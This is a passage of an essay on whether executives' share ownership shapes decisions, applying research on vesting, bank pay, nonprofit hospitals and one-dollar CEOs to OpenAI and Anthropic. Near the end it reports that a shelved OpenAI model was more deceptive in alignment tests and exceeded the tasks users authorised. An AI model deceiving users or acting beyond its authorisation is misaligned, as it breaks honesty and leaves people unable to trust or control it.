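### When shares are about to vest

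How far ahead a chief executive has reason to care about the share price depends on whether they will sell next month or must hold their shares for ten years. Total ownership doesn't measure this difference. Actual sales are a poor guide to its effect on decisions, because an executive may sell after hearing bad news that would have led to spending cuts anyway.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen therefore looked at the shares and options due to vest in each quarter. Boards had usually set those dates several years earlier, when they could hardly have known the company's prospects for that quarter. More detailed disclosure rules from 2006 let researchers estimate the dates.

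When the amount vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock, and growth in their companies' spending on research and equipment was lower by 0.2 percent of assets a year, or $20 million a year for a company with $10 billion of assets. The companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts, and the chief executives' sales clustered just after those forecasts.

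The personal gain seems oddly small compared with the cut. The figures imply that a chief executive sells, on average, a little under $1 million of shares a quarter, so even a share price 5 percent higher would bring in less than $50,000. A few executives may have much more at stake than the average. Executives may also be willing to spend other people's money for a small personal gain, as Adam Smith feared.

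Edmans and colleagues find evidence against two innocent explanations. One is that boards timed vesting for quarters in which they expected few good investments, but the result held for grants made at least two years earlier. The other is that chief executives were cutting waste, but a general drive for efficiency would probably have reduced other costs too, and those did not fall in the same quarters. The link was also generally weaker for younger chief executives, who have longer careers in which to suffer for a bad decision.

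Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner reached a similar conclusion in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* by studying a change in accounting rules. The change led some companies to let executives exercise their options early, and those companies then invested less. Two studies with different methods therefore support the claim that being able to sell soon causes executives to cut investment.

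It's harder to show that the cuts were bad for the companies, as Edmans (2019) acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*. Researchers then studied share buybacks and takeovers, whose later results are easier to follow. According to a summary by HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where one of the researchers works, chief executives with vesting equity appear to use both to lift the share price before they sell, and the companies are worth less in the long run.

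Safety research is much like the spending that these executives cut. It costs money now, and if it works, the benefit is that an accident doesn't happen. Anthropic's founders will face a similar temptation when they can start selling more of their shares, around May 2027. The studies are a reason to watch what Anthropic spends and announces in the months before then.

### The dispute over the banks

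After banks collapsed in 2008, many people blamed the way the banks paid their executives. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call this the "managerial incentives hypothesis", the idea that pay led executives to take risks that benefited themselves at the expense of long-term shareholders.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested whether weak incentives for chief executives had caused the crisis, using data on 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive had shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse, the opposite of what weak incentives would predict. An increase of one standard deviation in the dollars a chief executive stood to gain or lose from the share price was associated with a shareholder return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. Options and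 large cash bonuses had no clear link to worse results.

The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis, and many lost fortunes. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives probably took risks they wrongly thought shareholders would welcome.

There is a less comforting way to read the same result, because a bank's shareholders can gain from gambles that are bad for everyone else. Take a bank with $100 billion of assets that owes $93 billion, so that its shareholders own $7 billion, about the proportion in this sample. It makes a bet with an equal chance of winning or losing $10 billion. If it wins, the shareholders have $17 billion. If it loses, they have nothing, and somebody else bears the remaining $3 billion of losses:

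0.5 × $17 billion + 0.5 × 0 = $8.5 billion

The bet earns nothing on average, but it makes the shareholders $1.5 billion better off at the expense of the bank's lenders or the taxpayer. A chief executive with a lot of shares also gains. Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention this possibility but point out that a large personal stake could also make an executive more careful. Their study compares banks during a single crisis, so it can't show that shares caused the losses, but it is evidence against the idea that giving executives more shares reliably prevents disaster.

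Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, challenged the part of the story about lost fortunes. They added up what the five top executives at each of two failed investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had received since 2000. The losses in the crash were real. The Bear Stearns chairman's shares fell from $963 million at their peak to $61 million, and the Lehman chief executive's from $931 million to nothing. But both teams had been collecting bonuses and selling shares for years:

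| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | Over $300 million | Over $150 million |
| Share and option sales, 2000–2008 | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |
| Total cash received | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |

Each executive team had sold more shares before the collapse than it still held at the end. The executives made large net gains, while shareholders who had held their shares since 2000 lost most of their money.

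The two sets of facts are compatible. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold all their shares. They argue that people who can cash out in good years have less reason to worry about a bad one later. That seems to describe the incentive correctly, but evidence from two failed banks, with no surviving banks for comparison, can't show that the incentive changed any decision.

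Anthropic's founders have so far behaved differently from the Bear Stearns team. They kept nearly all of their shares when the company listed, so they would still lose most of their wealth if it collapsed. But each took out about $280 million, which is enough that a collapse would not ruin them.

### From listed companies to AI founders

The chief executives in these studies mostly ran established companies and owned small stakes in them. The typical bank chief executive owned 0.4 percent of the bank's shares. An AI founder may have billions of dollars at stake, and the studies don't show whether an incentive affects someone with $20 billion the same way it affects someone with $10 million. The large ownership study by Fabisik and colleagues also leaves out companies with more than one class of share, such as Meta and Anthropic.

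The findings about options apply much better to some AI executives than to others. Amodei's wealth is mainly in ordinary shares, which fall as well as rise. Musk's 1.3 billion restricted shares in SpaceX depend partly on targets for its market value, and Shue and Townsend note that such grants work much like options, paying nothing below the target and large rewards above it. They also found that new options had a weaker effect on people who already held many. Musk's existing stake of roughly $500 billion may restrain him in a similar way, since he could lose far more on it than he would forgo by missing a target.

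OpenAI has no daily share price, so its executives have no quarterly forecast to beat. Its value changes mainly when it raises money, so any temptation to make the company look good should be strongest before a funding round or the eventual listing. A chief executive without shares might feel that temptation too, because the company needs the cash.

The largest gap is that the researchers measured effects on companies and their investors, such as share returns, volatility, debt and research budgets, rather than harm to the public. A company can double its debt without endangering the public, and a harmful product can have little effect on its share price if the harm falls on strangers who never find out the cause. In the bank example, which is the closest to this problem, the shareholders' interests were part of the danger.

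Because Altman has no equity in OpenAI, he avoids the two harmful incentives with the strongest evidence behind them. He has no options that would reward a gamble, and no vesting date that would give him a reason to make results look better beforehand. A chief executive with ordinary shares that they could not sell for ten years would also avoid both incentives, but would still lose money if the company failed.

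## Executives who have no claim on profits

Almost every chief executive of a large company owns part of it, so most research on executives has little bearing on people in Altman's position. But thousands of people run nonprofit hospitals, where nobody can own shares. Others run companies controlled by a charitable foundation, and a few famous executives have worked for a salary of one dollar. Economists also have a theory of why people with no claim on profits might deserve more trust. It is the best support for the fourth premise of the no-equity argument, that someone not moved by money will take more care over safety.

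### Why customers might trust a nonprofit

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked why anyone would start a nonprofit when they could start a business and keep the profits. Their answer holds even if the founder is entirely selfish. In some trades, the seller can lower quality after the customer has paid, and the customer can't prove it in court. A nursery can hire cheaper staff, and a nursing home can keep its residents quiet with sedatives. A founder who has given up the right to take profits gains less from lowering quality, so customers are willing to pay more.

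The manager of a nonprofit can still enjoy its profits in the form of perks, such as a better office, longer holidays or an easier job. Perks are worth less than cash, because someone with cash could buy the same things or choose something better. Let d be what a dollar of perks is worth to the manager, somewhere between 0 and 1. Cutting quality also has a personal cost to the manager, B, which may be a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. If the cut saves S dollars:

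an owner cuts quality if S > B

a nonprofit manager cuts quality if d × S > B

Suppose that a cut nobody outside will notice saves $10 million, and that the manager dislikes making it as much as losing $6 million. An owner who keeps the cash comes out $4 million ahead and makes the cut. A nonprofit manager who finds perks worth half as much as cash would lose by it:

0.5 × $10 million − $6 million = −$1 million

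The two managers have the same conscience, but the nonprofit manager can do less with the money.

In the full model, quality can take any level. Suppose a manager dislikes lowering quality by one unit as much as losing b dollars. An owner then improves quality until the next unit would cost more than b dollars, while a nonprofit manager continues until it would cost more than b/d dollars. When d is one half, the nonprofit manager will pay up to 2b dollars for another unit, twice the owner's limit.

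Customers can rarely tell how much safety testing an AI company has done, so testing is the kind of quality the model covers. If Altman's lack of shares has the same effect as nonprofit status, he should be willing to spend more of OpenAI's money on testing than an equally conscientious owner would.

### Where the model stops working

Taking away the claim on profits only makes it easier for a manager who already dislikes cutting quality to act on that dislike. If the manager doesn't mind cutting quality (B is zero), the nonprofit manager makes the cut too, since $5 million worth of perks is better than nothing.

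Large sums can also outweigh the effect. The nonprofit manager in the example refuses to make a cut that saves $10 million but would make it to save anything over $12 million, and the release date of an AI model can be worth billions. But a manager who already has plenty of perks gains little from more, so d should fall as the sums grow. Glaeser and Shleifer use this idea to explain why donations improve quality at nonprofits.

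The assumption that d is less than 1 looks doubtful for the head of an AI company. It rests on the idea that a person with cash could buy the perks, but nobody can buy the job of running a leading AI laboratory for $10 million. If Altman would rather have another $10 million of computing power for OpenAI than $10 million in his own account, his d is above 1. If it were 1.2, the cut in the example would be worth $12 million to him. His net gain would be $6 million, compared with $4 million for an owner, so he would be more tempted to make the cut.

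The manager must also have no other way to profit. If the cut raised the value of the nonprofit manager's outside investments by $2 million, the manager would gain $1 million overall and make the cut. Altman has large outside investments and may still receive a grant of shares.

Glaeser and Shleifer add that nonprofit status reassures customers only if the founder can't later convert the organisation into a business and keep the profits. They thought American law made such a conversion hard enough that the commitment was "pretty credible". OpenAI's recapitalization in 2025 gave Altman nothing, so in his case the commitment has held so far. But it removed the limit on what investors and employees could gain, and employees do much of the work that safety depends on.

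Finally, the founder in the model gives up profits because customers will pay more for quality they care about. People who never use an AI system but could be harmed by it pay nothing for its safety, so a company could not charge more for protecting them.

### What hospitals reward

American hospitals are a good test because nonprofit and for-profit ones do similar work, often in the same city. Brickley and Van Horn (2002), in *Managerial Incentives in Nonprofit Organizations*, studied a large sample of nonprofit hospitals and found that chief executives earned more, and were less likely to leave, when the hospital had a higher return on its assets. They found no sign that boards explicitly rewarded charitable work. The link between poor financial results and departures seemed stronger than at for-profit hospitals.

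American tax law makes it risky for a charity to give executives a share of its profits, which may be why boards relied so much on the threat of dismissal. These chief executives had no shares but still had a financial reason to care about profits.

Later research has mostly found the same. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) followed 2,003 nonprofit hospitals from 2000 to 2018. Moving from the bottom fifth of hospitals by profit margin to the top fifth raised a chief executive's pay by about 13 percent, or roughly $75,000 at the average pay of $600,000. The chance of a chief executive leaving in a given year was 15.4 percent in the bottom fifth and 10.8 percent in the top. Pay had no reliable link to charity care, death rates or readmissions, but boards were more likely to replace a chief executive when patients were dissatisfied.

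Unlike Brickley and Van Horn, Lewellen and colleagues conclude that pay and departures respond less to results at nonprofits than at for-profits, mainly because for-profit chief executives own shares. The median head of a listed hospital chain held $27.2 million of equity and gained about $218,000 when the company's value rose by 1 percent. That is nearly three times what the head of a nonprofit hospital would gain by moving from the bottom fifth to the top. The comparison is rough because there were only 14 listed chains and their heads had much bigger jobs.

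An older study, *Does Managed Care Change the Management of Nonprofit Hospitals?*, covered about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals between 1992 and 1996 and found that executives' pay was, on average, very weakly linked to profit. The link became stronger where more patients belonged to health maintenance organisations, insurers that bargain hard over prices. Executives at less profitable hospitals also became more likely to lose their jobs. These boards responded to financial pressure by rewarding profit more, which suggests that a nonprofit board may not protect a careful chief executive from competition.

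Nonprofit hospitals reward their chief executives more for size than for profit. *The determinants of nonprofit hospital CEO compensation* (Jenkins, Short and Ho, 2024) found that an extra $100 million of profit went with about 5 percent more pay in 2019. Chief executives of hospitals or chains with at least 500 beds were paid more than five times as much as those with fewer than 100. Spending on charity care made no significant difference to pay. The paper also cites a 2017 survey in which 69 percent of hospital chief executives said financial performance affected their incentive pay, while 18 percent said serving the community did. *What do nonprofit hospitals reward?*, which used data from 2010 and 2015, likewise found no reliable evidence that boards paid more for treating patients who couldn't pay.

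These findings count against the second premise, that someone who owns none of a company gains no money from its success. They don't refute Glaeser and Shleifer's model, which is about quality, and the evidence on quality is more favorable to nonprofits. Lewellen and colleagues combined death rates, readmissions and patient satisfaction into an index on which the average hospital scores about zero. Nonprofits averaged 0.08 and for-profits −0.29. When nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, their scores fell by about 0.13, though hospitals that converted may already have been in trouble, so the conversion may not have caused the whole decline. The index also measures quality that outsiders can see, whereas the model predicts that nonprofits and for-profits differ most in quality that outsiders can't see.

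Nonprofit hospitals thus seem to provide somewhat better care even though their boards reward chief executives for profits. The most likely reason is that these hospitals have no shareholders asking for the money, not that their chief executives own no shares. OpenAI is closer to a for-profit hospital in that respect, because investors and employees own nearly three-quarters of it.

Having no shareholders may also weaken oversight. Lewellen and colleagues found that large nonprofit hospital chains had an average of 19.8 directors, compared with 9 at for-profit chains, and that the nonprofits' independent directors were usually unpaid and had less health care experience. Nonprofit hospitals with poor financial results were half as likely as for-profits to be taken over. A chief executive without shares may therefore answer to directors who also have little to gain from watching closely.

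### Companies owned by foundations

Charities control some of the largest companies in northern Europe. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs, and about 77 percent of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation, which funds scientific research, controls the brewer Carlsberg in much the same way. Economists call these charities industrial foundations. They have no owners, so the people who run them cannot keep the profits for themselves.

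Jensen and Meckling's theory suggests that such companies would waste money, but they don't seem to. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career studying why. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than others. Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn reported in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others.

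The longer survival and lower debt of foundation-owned companies suggest that they are run cautiously. But founders choose which companies to leave to a foundation, and they are unlikely to choose one that is about to fail, so these companies may have been unusually sound from the start. Low debt also protects the company but not necessarily the public. A charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, although a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. Bosch supplied engine-control units that Volkswagen and other carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests, and in 2019 it accepted a fine of €90 million for failures of supervision.

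Managers at these companies can also benefit from profits. Novo Nordisk pays its top executives partly in shares, with the number based on how well the company meets its targets. Ordinary employees seem to benefit too. Børsting and Thomsen found in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017) that foundation-owned companies in Denmark paid their staff better and kept them longer. This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's prediction that some of the money owners would have taken goes toward improving working conditions.

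In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared more than a hundred Danish companies owned by foundations and found higher profits where the foundation's board was more separate from the company, for example because fewer people sat on both boards. They argue that directors who are more distant from management judge it more as an owner would. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, nearly all of its foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

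A foundation's distance from the company it controls probably helps it enforce whatever goal it has, and in these Danish cases the goal was largely commercial. A charity that depends on a company's dividends can be as demanding as any investor. In May 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half in a year, the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. That autumn the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the company's board about how quickly to change course. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman took over as chairman of the company.

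### Working for a dollar

Altman's salary is small, but some executives have taken even less. Lee Iacocca accepted a salary of one dollar at the carmaker Chrysler in 1978 while he was asking Congress for a loan guarantee, and Steve Jobs later took the same salary at Apple. In *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), Sophia Hamm, Michael Jung and Clare Wang summarise their study of 93 such chief executives between 1993 and 2011 and report that they found two quite different groups.

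One group took the cut during a crisis. Their bonuses, options and share grants also fell, so the sacrifice was real, although it may have helped them keep their jobs for about a year and a half longer. The other group said they wanted to share the interests of shareholders. They tended to run growing companies and chair their own boards, and their companies' shares later outperformed those of comparable firms. Hamm and colleagues think these executives were signalling confidence. Investors seem to interpret the cut the same way, since *The curious case of one-dollar CEO salaries* (Danielova and Liao, 2024) found that share prices rose when companies presented it as a way to align the chief executive with shareholders.

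In *Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?* (2011), Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang studied 50 cases from 1992 to 2005 and concluded that the one-dollar salary was camouflage. At the median, these chief executives gave up about $610,000 in salary and received about $2 million more in options than others in their industry. Their total pay was about the same as that of other chief executives, after allowing for differences between the companies. Only 34 percent of their companies had a fully independent pay committee, compared with more than 67 percent of the others. Fortune's *A $1 CEO isn't a bargain* (2011) reported that half of the 50 faced obvious public relations risks, and that their companies' shares had fallen behind those of competitors after three years.

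*One dollar CEOs* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2019), a later article by the same researchers, found that these executives' total pay was higher than at similar companies, but by less when the company was restructuring. This partly reconciles the two sides, because Hamm and colleagues found real sacrifice at companies in trouble. The two sides still disagree about what happened to shareholders at the healthier companies, though the samples are so small that a few cases could explain the difference.

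Both studies found that executives with larger stakes were more likely to accept a one-dollar salary. In Loureiro and colleagues' sample, the median one-dollar chief executive owned 3.75 percent of the company, compared with 1.15 percent for the others, and 30 percent of the one-dollar group were on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. Someone who owns 3.75 percent of a $10 billion company has $375 million in shares and will hardly miss a salary. Altman's low pay comes with no such stake, so it can't be said to align him with shareholders. No one has found a hidden grant of OpenAI shares behind it.

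Loureiro and colleagues also suggest that a token salary can draw attention away from benefits other than pay, such as pet projects and favoured investments. This version of the camouflage reading fits Altman better, because his lack of equity was well known long before most people had heard of his stake in Helion. But that shows only what the public noticed, and he may not have meant to distract anyone.

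In 2006 John Mackey, the chief executive of the grocery chain Whole Foods, gave a reason much like Altman's for cutting his salary to a dollar. He said, "I have enough money," and that he wanted to do some good in the world. The next year it emerged that he had spent about seven years posting under a false name on a Yahoo message board, where he praised Whole Foods' shares and criticized a competitor that the company was now trying to buy. He may have been sincere about the money, but he still cared a great deal about winning.

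### Which comparison fits OpenAI

| | Chief executive's equity | Chief executive's salary | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None directly | $76,001 (2023) | A foundation with about 26 percent of the shares |
| Nonprofit hospitals | None, because there are no shares | About $600,000 on average, with bonuses | Usually the existing directors |
| Foundation-owned companies | Often some shares | Ordinary executive pay | A foundation with most of the votes |
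| One-dollar chief executives | 3.75 percent at the median | $1 or less | Shareholders |

Nonprofit hospitals are the best guide to Altman's personal incentives because their chief executives own no part of them, yet boards can still make those executives care about profit and growth. But hospital chief executives usually depend on their salaries, while a $75,000 raise would mean nothing to Altman. Hospitals also don't have to raise money from investors who expect their shares to multiply in value.

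Foundation-owned companies are closer to OpenAI in structure, since a charity controls a business in which others hold most of the shares. The Danish evidence suggests this arrangement can last for generations without ruining the company. But that evidence comes mostly from mature firms that pay dividends and can grow at their own pace, whereas OpenAI is spending heavily to keep up with its competitors.

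The threat of dismissal keeps hospital chief executives attentive to their boards. That threat is probably also weaker for Altman, because staff and investors quickly reversed his dismissal in 2023.

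## What decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic show

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, but Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, while Amodei owns about $20 billion of Anthropic. If owning shares makes a chief executive hurry, the two companies should behave differently, but so far the difference is hard to find. Money most clearly changed what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the money at stake belonged to staff and investors.

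### What each view predicts

It helps to state each theory's predictions before looking at the decisions, because almost any decision can be made to fit a theory afterwards. Supporters of the no-equity argument think owning shares makes an executive hurry. Investors who wanted Altman to own shares think ownership makes an executive protect the company's value. The chief executive's own shares may instead matter little, because competitors, staff and funders push any chief executive the same way.

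| Decision | If shares make an executive hurry | If shares make an executive protective | If the executive's shares matter little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of releases | OpenAI is slower | OpenAI is faster | Both keep up with competitors |
| A model that does badly in safety tests | OpenAI holds it back more readily | Anthropic holds it back more readily | Both hold it back about equally often |
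| Fundraising | OpenAI raises less | OpenAI raises more, on worse terms | Both raise what their computing costs |
| Restructuring | OpenAI keeps its limits on profit | OpenAI gives more away to investors | The structure changes when funders and staff insist |

The fundraising predictions in the middle column come from dilution, which an executive with no shares has no personal reason to mind.

### November 2023

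On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman. Three were outsiders with no stake in the company, and the fourth was Sutskever, the chief scientist. Tasha McCauley, one of the outsiders, later testified that Altman had resisted oversight and that the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. The Mendocino Voice reported that she had joined the board believing OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

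The dismissal came when the staff had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of shares, mostly from employees, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The previous sale had valued it at $29 billion, so shares worth $1 million then would now fetch up to $3 million. If the 770 employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each, though former employees and other investors could also sell.

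The sellers had not yet received their money. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) described the sale as "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. The Information reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell either no longer expected a sale or expected a lower price.

Investors could not vote the directors out, but they could pressure them in other ways. Some explored a lawsuit, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla called on the new interim chief executive to quit. Shontell understood that one venture capital firm had helped draft the petition circulating among staff. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. That made a threat to leave much more credible, because nobody who left would be out of work.

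By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned (count from The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Altman was back by late Tuesday, and The Information reported that the share sale was on track again. The sale, in which Altman had no shares to sell, closed in February 2024.

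The timing suggests that money mattered to the staff, and a few of them said so. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarizes Business Insider interviews in which one employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff". Wccftech reported that others felt pressure to sign the letter.

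These were a handful of anonymous people, and the staff had plenty of other reasons to sign. The directors had barely explained themselves, many employees liked Altman, and anyone who thought the company would collapse would have feared for its mission as well as their savings. Signing also became less risky as more colleagues signed. Nobody knows how many would have signed if their shares had been worthless.

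Sutskever's actions are the hardest to explain by money. He testified in 2026 that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, Reuters (2026) reported. The same shares would have been worth at least $700 million at the 2023 price, yet he voted to dismiss Altman. After colleagues spent the weekend pressing him to change sides, he apologised and signed the staff letter on Monday. His large stake didn't stop him from taking a step that could have made it worthless, though it may have helped change his mind.

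*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers a general explanation based on "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way market pressure leads companies to shed their social aims. Hart and Zingales had ordinary shareholders in mind, whereas OpenAI had kept its investors from electing the board. But OpenAI had given shares in its future profits to its employees and to Microsoft, and either could cripple it, the employees by withdrawing their work and Microsoft by withdrawing its computers. The chapter calls such people and firms "superstakeholders". Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

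The chapter's explanation of what happened inside OpenAI is openly speculative, but its account of who had power doesn't depend on anyone's private motives. Three directors with no financial stake, joined by Sutskever, dismissed a chief executive with no shares. Staff and investors with a lot of money at stake got the decision reversed within five days. The directors would have faced the same staff letter even if Altman had cared nothing for money.

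It is harder to establish whether the reversal made OpenAI less careful. Rosie Campbell, who worked there on preparing for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. But Campbell also said the company had been moving from research towards products throughout her years there, so that shift had begun before November 2023. Helen Toner and McCauley (2024) argued in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published in The Economist, that a company cannot be relied on to govern itself under pressure to make a profit, and that governments have to regulate.

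### A deadline worth $20 billion

When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, investors got a contractual right to ask for their money back if the company didn't change its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). OpenAI would also owe them 9 percent interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* If that rate was annual, OpenAI would have owed about $7.8 billion after two years.

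The next contract was stricter. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and the rest in December. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI finished its recapitalization by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances, and $10 billion if it didn't.

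Meeting the deadline was therefore worth $20 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The company completed the recapitalization in October, and SoftBank paid the last of its own share on 26 December.

OpenAI's restructuring removed the cap on what investors and employees could earn, which counts against the prediction that a chief executive without equity would keep the limits on profit. Altman gained no shares from the restructuring, which counts against the suspicion that he did it to enrich himself, unless he was relying on being granted shares later.

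OpenAI agreed to the investors' terms, so it was partly responsible for the pressure they created. A chief executive who already wants a new structure may welcome a deadline, since it is easier to tell a hesitant board that $20 billion depends on its answer than to argue the case from scratch. The contracts show how strong the pressure was by the end of 2025, but they don't show who wanted it.

The investors didn't get everything they might have wanted. OpenAI's charitable foundation still appoints the directors, although a lawyer told Transformer that removing the foundation's control would make the company significantly more valuable to investors. They still put in another $122 billion in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so they evidently accepted this arrangement.

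David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that the nonprofit had given up a lot in the recapitalization, and in an earlier deal with Microsoft, without properly valuing what it got in return. The "protective" view predicts this of an executive who owns nothing. But Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion.

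OpenAI and Anthropic have raised comparable sums. OpenAI took in about $170 billion in the three rounds between October 2024 and March 2026. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz. Amodei and his fellow founders kept selling new shares even though each sale reduced their own percentage stakes.

### More staff with more to lose

OpenAI's employees have far more at stake than they did when they signed the letter. The Information reported that the company's stock pay was $4.4 billion in a single year, apparently 2024, which was more than five times the previous year's figure and 119 percent of revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that stock pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, which comes to about $6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put that at 46 percent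 of revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent at 18 technology companies.

Anthropic's staff are richer still. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. Early employees probably hold most of it, so the typical employee would have much less.

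Employees this rich have a reason to resist a costly delay, but wealth could also make them more independent. Someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to resign over a dangerous release, while someone whose shares are still locked up has a strong reason to stay and keep quiet. Employees' influence on safety may therefore depend on when they can sell as well as how much they own.

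Rich employees don't always want to develop AI faster. Axios reported in November 2026 that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop.

### "Financially, what will take me to 1B?"

Musk's lawsuit produced rare evidence of what an AI executive privately thinks about money. In August 2017, OpenAI's founders were deciding whether to create a for-profit company. Brockman was weighing that choice in his personal journal when he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?"

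Musk's lawyer, Molo, questioned Brockman about it in May 2026. Local News Matters reported that Brockman explained that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that Brockman now had nearly $30 billion and asked whether he had given the extra $29 billion back to the nonprofit. Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

The entry shows that Brockman thought about personal wealth while considering OpenAI's structure, but not that wealth decided the matter. Most people wonder what a job will pay, and his notes from that November rank a well-funded nonprofit as his second choice, ahead of leaving to start something new.

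Musk's lawyers also quoted entries in which Brockman worried about misleading Musk. In one, he wrote that converting to a for-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to that reply, Brockman and Sutskever were then considering Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and later create a for-profit without his approval, so they refused because they feared getting stuck in a structure that couldn't raise enough money. This is a reasonable reading of the November entries, but OpenAI doesn't discuss the line about a billion dollars.

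In a less famous passage of the same notes, Brockman recorded Altman as saying that he cared most about the best result and wanted the other two motivated. If they weren't going to be happy in a nonprofit, Altman said, "let's figure out the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. One of the two had been working out how to make a billion dollars, though being happy needn't have meant being rich. OpenAI also chose which notes to publish. But if the record is accurate, Altman was willing to change OpenAI's structure to keep his colleagues happy.

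The verdict in Musk's lawsuit doesn't help in judging Brockman's and Altman's motives, because neither the jury nor the judge decided whether they had betrayed the charity. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", Fortune reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

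### Two delays in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 both companies made decisions that looked likely to cost them money. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

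Two months later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

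The no-equity argument predicts the first decision but not the second. Amodei went ahead with the delay even though it would have cost him about $200 million on paper if it lowered Anthropic's value by just 1 percent. He also went further than his company had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz had concluded from its filing in October that Anthropic would not slow down alone and wanted any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

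OpenAI did not release the model, even though Brockman would lose about $300 million if the company's value fell by 1 percent. Because he has that stake, the decision is not a clear example of what happens when nobody at the top has shares, either.

Both decisions may also have cost the companies less money than they seem to. A business that lets an AI agent handle its email or accounts doesn't want one that deceives it or exceeds its instructions, so releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could have lost OpenAI customers. At Anthropic, postponing a training run frees computing power to serve paying customers. Its founders can't start selling more of their shares until around May 2027, so the share price has time to recover from a pause that might end in January.

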